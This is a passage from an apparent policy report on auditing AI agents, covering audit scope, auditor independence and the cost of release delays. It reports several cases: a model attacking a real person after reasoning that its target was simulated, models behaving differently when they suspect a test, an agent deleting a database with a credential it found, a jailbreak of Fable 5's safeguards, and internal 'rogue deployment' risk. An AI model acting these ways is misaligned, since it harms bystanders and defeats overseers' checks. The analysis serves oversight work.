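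Reading the model's reasoning helps only partly, because just 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, included any explicit thought about harm. Mythos 5 often concluded from poor evidence that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred this from a file written for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers keep in their projects. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this "motivated reasoning", and it could also fool a monitor that accepts its premises.

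Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 too heavily for finishing tasks, but they could not test this because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained it. A deep auditor with the training records might be able to test it. The result would be much more useful than another count of attacks, because the same training might have produced the same fault in other models.

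### When a model recognises the test

AISI then built 100 simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models on them. Each challenge named the permitted target, and the researchers recorded how often a model tried to send malicious code to somebody else.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short | Runs in which it said its tool results were fake |
|---|---|---|---|
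| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
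| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because of obstacles, such as difficulty creating an account, so it might attack where those obstacles are missing. An audit can also miss rare failures. If an auditor ran Mythos 5.1 only 100 times, there would be a 74% chance of seeing no attempt.

A model that suspects it is being tested can skew an audit's results in either direction. If it thinks the victims are fake, it may attack more readily than in real use, which could explain part of Astra's 32%. If it thinks its ethics are being tested, it may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an ethics test in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models attacked far less, but they also suspected an ethics test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was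 real.

The July incident weakens a common excuse for bad test results, that the model knew it was being tested. Mythos 5 also described its target as simulated when it attacked a real person. A model that convinces itself of this during a test could do the same in real use. AISI therefore advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as simulated.

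More realistic tests would help, but each new generation of models may still recognise them as tests. Auditors could also look at records of ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. With access to a model's inner workings, they could try to suppress its internal representations of being tested and see whether it behaves worse. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and saw somewhat more misbehaviour. Both methods need access that a customer does not have.

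### Changes after the audit

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. In August, for example, automatic approval became the default for many customers of Anthropic's coding agent. An auditor who had finished in July might have assumed that a person was reading every command.

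Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For the email agent, an auditor might state that a finding holds for a particular model version, with no new tools, and with human approval for payments above $200. If the seller raised the limit to $2,000, monitoring software would mark the finding as out of date. Customers would know they could no longer rely on it, although nobody would yet know whether the agent had become dangerous.

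This works well for settings that software can read, but less well when customers start giving an unchanged agent riskier work, because no version number changes.

### Harm before release

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote in July that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" (Axios). The incidents of 2026 support this. One of the four Claude break-ins happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic discovered it only in August. An auditor who tested only the finished model before launch would probably not have learned of it.

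Developers often run models internally with some safeguards off. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded from a four-company pilot that agents in internal use plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

Auditors can also cause harm. AISI is about as careful as any evaluator, yet one of its tests led a model to attack a stranger. Testers switch off safeguards to find out what a model can really do, which makes a mistake in isolating the test more dangerous. AISI has since stopped giving models live internet access by default in its cyber tests and has improved its monitoring. Any law that required much more testing would have to set security rules for the testers.

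### What deep access has found

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence so far that confidential access changes what an outsider can conclude. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February report and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR thought the sample and questions were too weak to show much about overall risk.

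The review of Anthropic's August report found that the company's public and private accounts differed. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the confidential version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

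METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. But "not yet" suggests a figure well below two, and only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out how close it was. Audits may often be most useful for finding cases like this, where nobody has lied but the public has the wrong impression.

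Preparing records for outside reviewers can also reveal problems. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from tests that had internet access. Staff noticed the missing set, which included the January break-in, while gathering records to share with METR.

The later assessment of research at Anthropic was less precise. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It was still very uncertain after eleven weeks of privileged access, though an outsider with only public information would have had even less evidence.

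### Who can check the auditor

METR's six evaluators at Anthropic work in the company's offices, on its equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). In the November assessment, METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on what was removed. By contrast, METR said of its four-company pilot that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

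On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to the company about the Anthropic redactions. On 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information, because sharing it could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

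OpenAI's four embedded assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms OpenAI announced in mid-November, they publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay of even a few weeks could push a warning from before a launch to after it. The arrangement is too new to judge by its results.

A company can have more than one auditor check its evidence without publishing all of it. For the AISI study, a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group read versions with sensitive details removed. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for a separate review. Parliament could ask a second evaluator with security clearance to read METR's evidence and report whether it supports the conclusions. This would give outsiders a second opinion without revealing anything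 to a rival.

Each additional reader also adds another way for secrets to leak. METR disclosed two security incidents this year, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator holding several developers' secrets will attract more skilled attackers.

### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting plants had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there, which they described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

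- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Other engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when about 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator.

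This is strong evidence that paying an auditor can corrupt an audit, because plants were randomly assigned to the new rules. The researchers introduced the rules together, so we can't tell which one mattered most. The result also gives critics of AI companies a good reason to distrust any scheme that lets the developer pick its own auditor, as the September accord does.

The financial conflict is weaker at some AI evaluators. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it free access to their models, and AISI is a government body. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that safety claims rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors they select. But even an unpaid evaluator may soften a report to keep its access, which the Gujarat experiment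 did not test. The Federation's proposed clearinghouse, which would accredit and fund evaluators, could help more if it also controlled which evaluators got access to models.

Random assignment would be harder to arrange in AI than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could do the same job. There are about five leading AI developers and only a handful of organisations able to audit them deeply. Replacing an evaluator by lottery after it has spent a year learning a company's systems would also waste much of that knowledge.

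The surprise repeat measurements may be the hardest part to copy. Two engineers can measure the same chimney with the same instrument and compare the result with a legal limit, but two AI auditors may reasonably disagree about whether a safety team had enough influence or what a model's reasoning meant. Still, a second team could rerun a sample of tests, recount the incidents in a log and check that the auditor interviewed the people it listed. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose, modelled on the body that inspects American accounting firms, could begin with those checks.

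### Auditing the wrong thing

Even an honest, skilful auditor can fail if the rules give it the wrong job. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns of three ways this could happen.

Assessors might overlook the most important ways that harm arises, as they would under a rule that covered only public releases. They might also neglect the harms that affect most people. The main federal proposals concentrate on catastrophes, so auditors working under them could do excellent work without ever checking how often an agent deletes a small company's records.

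Assessment could also protect companies more than the public. Under the legal protection first proposed in California's SB 813, for example, a victim could have lost the chance of compensation because a shallow audit had missed the fault that caused the harm.

A 2021 New York City law requires annual bias audits of software that employers use to choose staff, but it largely lets employers decide whether their software counts. Researchers checked 391 employers and found only 18 that had published an audit. They could not tell whether the others were breaking the law or had decided it did not apply to them. A law on agents would need a definition that sellers could not interpret to exclude their own products.

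### Failures an audit would catch or miss

A deep audit most reliably finds weaknesses that exist before anything goes wrong and leave traces in settings, documents or frequent behaviour. It is most likely to miss behaviour that is rare, new or dependent on something outside the company.

| Failure | Would a deep audit catch it? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can delete live records without confirmation | Probably | The auditor reads its permissions |
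| A test that should be isolated has internet access | Probably, if the auditor inspects it before it runs | The auditor examines the network |
| An agent often exceeds its instructions | Probably | A few dozen realistic runs are enough |
| A public risk report is rosier than the private one | Probably | The auditor compares them |
| An agent misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test | Perhaps | Records of real use may reveal it; ordinary tests may not |
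| A developer deliberately hides a training run | Probably not at AAL-2 | The auditor sees only samples of the records |
| An agent fails once in a million tasks | Probably not before release | Too few tests, and no records of use yet |
| An update adds a fault after the audit | Not without continuous monitoring | The auditor examined an earlier version |
| Agents from several companies fail together | Probably not | Each auditor sees one company |

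Several of the worst recent failures belong near the top of this table. In the four Claude break-ins, the people who set up the tests wrongly believed that the models had no internet connection, so the models operated on the same assumption. An engineer who tried to open an outside web page from inside the test would have found the mistake in seconds. But a developer may run thousands of tests a week, and an auditor can inspect only some of them, so the auditor would do better to make sure that the company checks the connection automatically every time.

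It is less clear whether a deep audit would have caught the PocketOS deletion. An auditor working at Anthropic could not have known that a small customer had left a powerful credential in an unrelated file. But the auditor could have tested whether the model, on finding a credential nobody had told it to use, used it or stopped to ask. If the model used the credential in even one run out of 20, about 60 runs would have given the auditor a 95% chance of seeing this at least once.

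## What would waiting for an audit cost?

A few dozen test runs might take an afternoon, but a deep audit can take months. If an agent stays off the market until its audit ends, users go without it and the seller loses sales, perhaps to rivals. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how quickly the audit reduces the danger and whose losses are counted.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has an agent ready to release. All the figures here are invented. The agent has a 10% chance of causing $5 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $500 million. Each week of auditing cuts the remaining chance by about 22%, because the developer fixes what the auditor finds. Each week of delay costs society $20 million in benefits from the agent.

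The first week of the audit reduces the expected harm by about $111 million, well above the $20 million that a week of delay costs. The seventh week reduces it by about $25 million and the eighth by only $19 million, so the best time to stop is early in the eighth week.

More generally, let c be the cost of a week's delay, H the harm, p the chance of it at the start, and k the rate at which the audit cuts that chance. Let s be the share of the harm that the decision-maker bears. After a delay of T weeks, the decision-maker's expected cost is cT + s p H e^(−kT), which is lowest when

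T = (1/k) ln(s k p H / c),

or when T is zero, if the fraction is 1 or less. A weekly cut of 22% corresponds to k = 0.25. The table assumes that the seller would receive all of the agent's benefits, so it also loses the $20 million a week.

| Who decides | Weekly cost of delay | Share of harm counted | k | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $20 million | All | 0.25 | 7.3 weeks |
| A seller that also loses $30 million a week to rivals | $50 million | All | 0.25 | 3.7 weeks |
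| The same seller, bearing a tenth of the harm | $50 million | 10% | 0.25 | None |
| Society, with a weak audit | $20 million | All | 0.02 | None |

The seller in the second row pays for all the harm but still stops too early, because it counts the $30 million a week it loses to rivals. This money is not a cost to society, since the rivals gain it. If a rule made every rival wait equally long, nobody would gain a head start, and the seller's best delay would rise to 7.3 weeks.

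That rule would not change the decision of the seller in the third row. Even if a seller lost nothing to rivals by waiting, it would wait only if it bore more than 16% of the harm. In this example, escaping most of the harm matters more than the race does, because the 3.7-week audit still gives society about 83% of the net benefit of the 7.3-week one, while skipping the audit gives it none. A law would therefore have to require the audit itself or make the seller pay for much more of the harm.

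In the fourth row, the first week of the audit prevents about $10 million of expected harm but costs $20 million. Waiting for an audit that weak would be a mistake for anyone. A good audit can also go on too long. After about 25 weeks, the delay would have cost as much as the harm the audit prevented, so a six-month wait would be worse than no audit.

### What the example leaves out

The best length of delay depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows, such as the size of the possible harm. With the other assumptions unchanged, the best delay would be 16.5 weeks if the possible harm were $50 billion, and zero if it were $500 million.

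Real audits also don't reduce risk at a steady rate. An auditor may find the obvious faults in the first week and never find the rarest ones, which would favour a shorter wait. But the formula treats a 10% chance of losing $5 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $500 million, so people who especially want to avoid disasters would wait longer.

The example also assumes that all the harm happens after release, but delaying release does not prevent an accident during internal use. And the example ignores harm that the agent might prevent. If an agent finds security flaws for the people who maintain hospital software, each week of delay leaves those flaws open longer.

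### How long audits take and how many people can do them

In 2025, METR got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release. In 2026, some testers told Axios they were getting only days of access. The two lowest audit levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, AAL-1 and AAL-2, would take from a few weeks to many months. A wait of about seven weeks would be longer than most recent pre-release tests but shorter than a typical AAL-2 audit.

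For a large developer, delay would cost far more than the auditor's fee. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs at least $1 million. If a week's delay costs $20 million, that minimum equals the cost of about eight hours of delay. The developer should pay for a second team if that would finish the audit a week sooner.

Computing power can be expensive too. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia's older A100 chip for automated attacks against the model's safeguards. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost just over $1 million. The work would take about 29 days on a thousand of these chips, or about three days on 10,000.

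People are harder to add, because only a handful of organisations can audit the leading developers deeply. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and each model needs a seven-week audit. The audits would take 140 weeks of work a year, enough to keep about three teams busy. But if all five developers had a model ready in the same month, two of them would have to wait an extra seven weeks, at a cost of $140 million each.

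The small number of developers also makes it difficult for an audit firm to stay independent. Brundage and colleagues point out that people in other industries often become concerned when one client provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. To keep every client below 15%, a firm would need at least seven clients paying equal fees, but there are only about five leading AI developers. Firms could take on other work, or the money could come from a common fund.

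More time for testing does not always produce a clearer answer. When METR measured how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, the result depended heavily on how METR chose to score the tests. Running the same tests for another month would not have settled which scoring choice was right.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June is a real example of delay, although it happened after release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while only a few trusted organisations could use Mythos 5. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone.

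The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

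Anthropic has an interest in making the problem look minor, and the government saw it differently. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the company had "refused to fix" the weakness. But more than 100 cybersecurity experts wanted the order reversed, according to *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026).

During the withdrawal, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. This was a check of one weakness, not a deep audit. The fix also has a lasting drawback, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

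Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after 14 days, but Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone for 19 days. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) estimated the damage to Anthropic while the order was still in force, and left its central forecast of the company's annual revenue rate in May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion. Anthropic's coding agent, its fastest-growing product, ran on older models that the order did not affect.

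The forecast worsened mainly in its bad outcomes. FutureSearch cut the chance that Anthropic would sell shares to the public by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, and its low-end estimate of the company's value after the sale from $750 billion to $627 billion. Once the order ended, it raised the low-end estimate to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its share sale on 18 November. FutureSearch's figures are one forecaster's estimates, not measured losses, but they suggest a large company can survive a short withdrawal quite easily.

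Uncertainty about how long the order would last was probably a large part of the cost. On 18 June, FutureSearch thought Fable 5 would most likely return in late July, but its 80% range ran to the end of January 2027. A business can plan for a 19-day wait more easily if it knows the length in advance than if the wait might last three weeks or seven months. Constellation Research concluded in *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the main lesson was the lack of a set process for government approval.

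The industry also had no agreed way to judge how serious a weakness was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each weakness by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can use it, and how easily others can discover it. If Anthropic's account is correct, Amazon's technique would score low on the first of these. Such a scale could help a regulator decide whether to stop a model or let sales continue while the developer fixes the weakness.

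### The limited first release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a shorter and more orderly delay. On 26 June, OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, reports that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI released the model to the public 13 days later, on 9 July.

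CAISI ran the review, and senior officials including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took part. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*). This suggests the delay achieved something, but without a list of the changes, outsiders can't tell whether they fixed serious or minor problems. OpenAI had already spent several weeks testing its safeguards before the limited release began.

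The government was partly improvising. It was still developing its voluntary 30-day review, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* reported that the order creating the review did not mention CAISI. OpenAI agreed to the limits because it thought this was the best way to get to a wider release within weeks, but it said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

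Anthropic probably gained a little from the timing. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, so for eight days the public could use Anthropic's best public model but not OpenAI's. If a rule had set the same waiting period for both companies, neither would have depended on when officials happened to finish with the other.

### What users and small companies lose

A user who has to wait for a new agent can usually keep using the old one, so they lose only the difference in value between the two. Prices give a rough idea of that difference. FutureSearch reports that Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) for its new class of models, and $25 for its Opus models. A company that chose the new model for work producing 100 million tokens a week presumably thought it was worth at least $2,500 a week more than Opus. Over 19 days, that comes to about $6,800.

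Customers can also miss out on savings. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model in the series, performs about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. A business that spent $10,000 a month on GPT-5.5 and could have switched to Terra missed about $2,200 in savings during the 13-day delay. Such losses are small for each customer but could be large in total across millions of customers.

Some users lose much more. A security team may need the new model because the old one can't find a particular flaw, and attackers may not wait. For those users, early access matters more than a quick public release.

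Delay hurts a small developer more than a large one. During the withdrawal, Anthropic could still sell its older models. A start-up with one agent and six months of cash would spend more than a quarter of that cash during a seven-week wait, even before paying the auditor. Most American proposals exempt small developers, but the exemption does not help a start-up whose product runs on a large developer's delayed model. Advance notice would help more, because the start-up could keep its product working on an older model and avoid promising customers a launch date it can't meet.

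### Foreign and open-weight models

Customers can also turn to models that no American audit covers. The day after Anthropic switched off Fable 5, the Beijing company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as fully open. *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reports that developers and businesses around the world were reconsidering their dependence on American technology. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said a rally in Zhipu's shares showed that investors had immediately understood the opportunity. Fortune (2026) warned that foreign customers might move to models made in their own countries.

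It's harder to say how many customers switched. A rise in a share price reflects what investors expected, and Shen notes that leading American models still had a significant technological lead. The order also applied specifically to foreigners and came without warning. A short audit with a published timetable would give customers abroad much less reason to leave.

How much switching matters depends on the kind of harm. Suppose, in the invented example, that accidents are proportional to the number of customers, and that some customers move permanently to an unaudited agent with the original 10% risk. If a fifth of all customers switched, the 7.3-week audit would still reduce the expected harm from $500 million to about $164 million. Even after counting the cost of the delay, the audit would be worthwhile unless about 65% or more switched.

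Deliberate misuse is different, because an attacker can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards. If a freely available model can do the same damage, delaying the American one barely slows the attacker down, even if every honest customer waits. This is why Anthropic's finding that Kimi K2.7 could write the same exploit code is a good argument against the June order. It is a much weaker argument against delaying a model that can do something no available model can do.

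If a developer keeps working on its next model during each audit, a seven-week wait before every release makes each one seven weeks late, so after ten releases the developer is still only seven weeks behind its original schedule. People who worry about China sometimes talk as though each audit would shrink the United States' lead further. That would happen if audits also stopped staff from using new models for research, because they use each model to help build the next. A rule covering internal use could therefore shrink the lead far more than a rule covering only public release, although it would also prevent harms that a release-only rule misses.

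### What drug approval shows about delay

The United States began requiring review of new drugs before sale after a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now aims to decide on a standard application within ten months of accepting it for review, or six months for a priority drug. In the invented example, a ten-month wait would cost about $870 million, well above the $500 million of expected harm.

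Drug companies can tolerate the delay better than agent developers can. A patent stops rivals from selling the same drug, and Congress lets companies extend the patent to recover some of the time lost to review. An approved drug also stays the same for years, while an agent might be out of date before a ten-month review ended. And the FDA can judge a drug from trials that compare patients who took it with patients who did not, but nobody has an equally well-established test for agents.

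The FDA's experience shows that money can shorten waits for review. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees and use them to hire more reviewers. Approval had often taken more than two years, and the typical time fell by roughly half over the next decade. AI developers could pay for more auditors in the same way, though training them would take time.

The sedative thalidomide shows another benefit of waiting. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. While the company tried to satisfy her, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. Most American families escaped the harm because other countries had used the drug first. If every AI developer had to wait, this kind of evidence would exist only if some people could use the agent early.

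### Ways to shorten the wait

Staged release provides that evidence. A developer first gives the agent to a limited group, then to more people as the audit continues. If the first group receives 40% of the agent's weekly benefits, each week of delay costs $12 million instead of $20 million, so a longer audit of about 9.4 weeks becomes worthwhile. This calculation ignores any harm the first group causes, so staged release works best when those users can contain a mistake.

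The first group also has to resemble later users in some ways. Security experts at a large bank may never make the mistakes that a small clinic would. Fable 5's weakness emerged within three days of its public launch, even though Anthropic had doubled its safeguards staff during the previous month. If Anthropic had given Amazon's researchers the finished product and its safeguards a week earlier, they might have found the problem before the launch. The choice of group also affects competition, because early access can give a company an advantage over one without it. Published criteria would be fairer than having officials approve customers one by one.

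A developer could instead release the agent to everyone with limited permissions. The first version might read a company's records but not delete them, or make payments only up to $200. If these limits reduced the possible harm in the invented example from $5 billion to $500 million, the best delay would fall to zero, and the developer could release the limited version immediately and remove the limits after the audit. Fable 5 does something a little like this by passing blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. But the limits have to be built into the accounts and software the agent uses, because written rules did not stop the agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

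Starting the audit during development would shorten the wait without making the audit less thorough. If an auditor began five weeks before the agent was ready, a 7.3-week audit would delay the release by 2.3 weeks, at a cost of about $47 million instead of $147 million. The auditor would still have to check that the final version matched the one it had studied. Standard contracts would also shorten the wait, because auditors usually negotiate separate confidential terms with each developer before they begin. Since the June withdrawal, Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with its own technical staff working alongside the testers.

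For later versions, an auditor could examine only what had changed. If a developer replaced one classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, the auditor could test the new classifier and keep its earlier findings about the company's management and security. This could cut the wait from weeks to days. But Brundage and colleagues warn that safe parts can form an unsafe whole, and that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new review. An agent that can only read private files may be safe, and so may one that can only send email, but an agent that can do both can leak the files. The auditor would therefore need to test how each new tool works with the old ones, even if the developer had changed nothing else.
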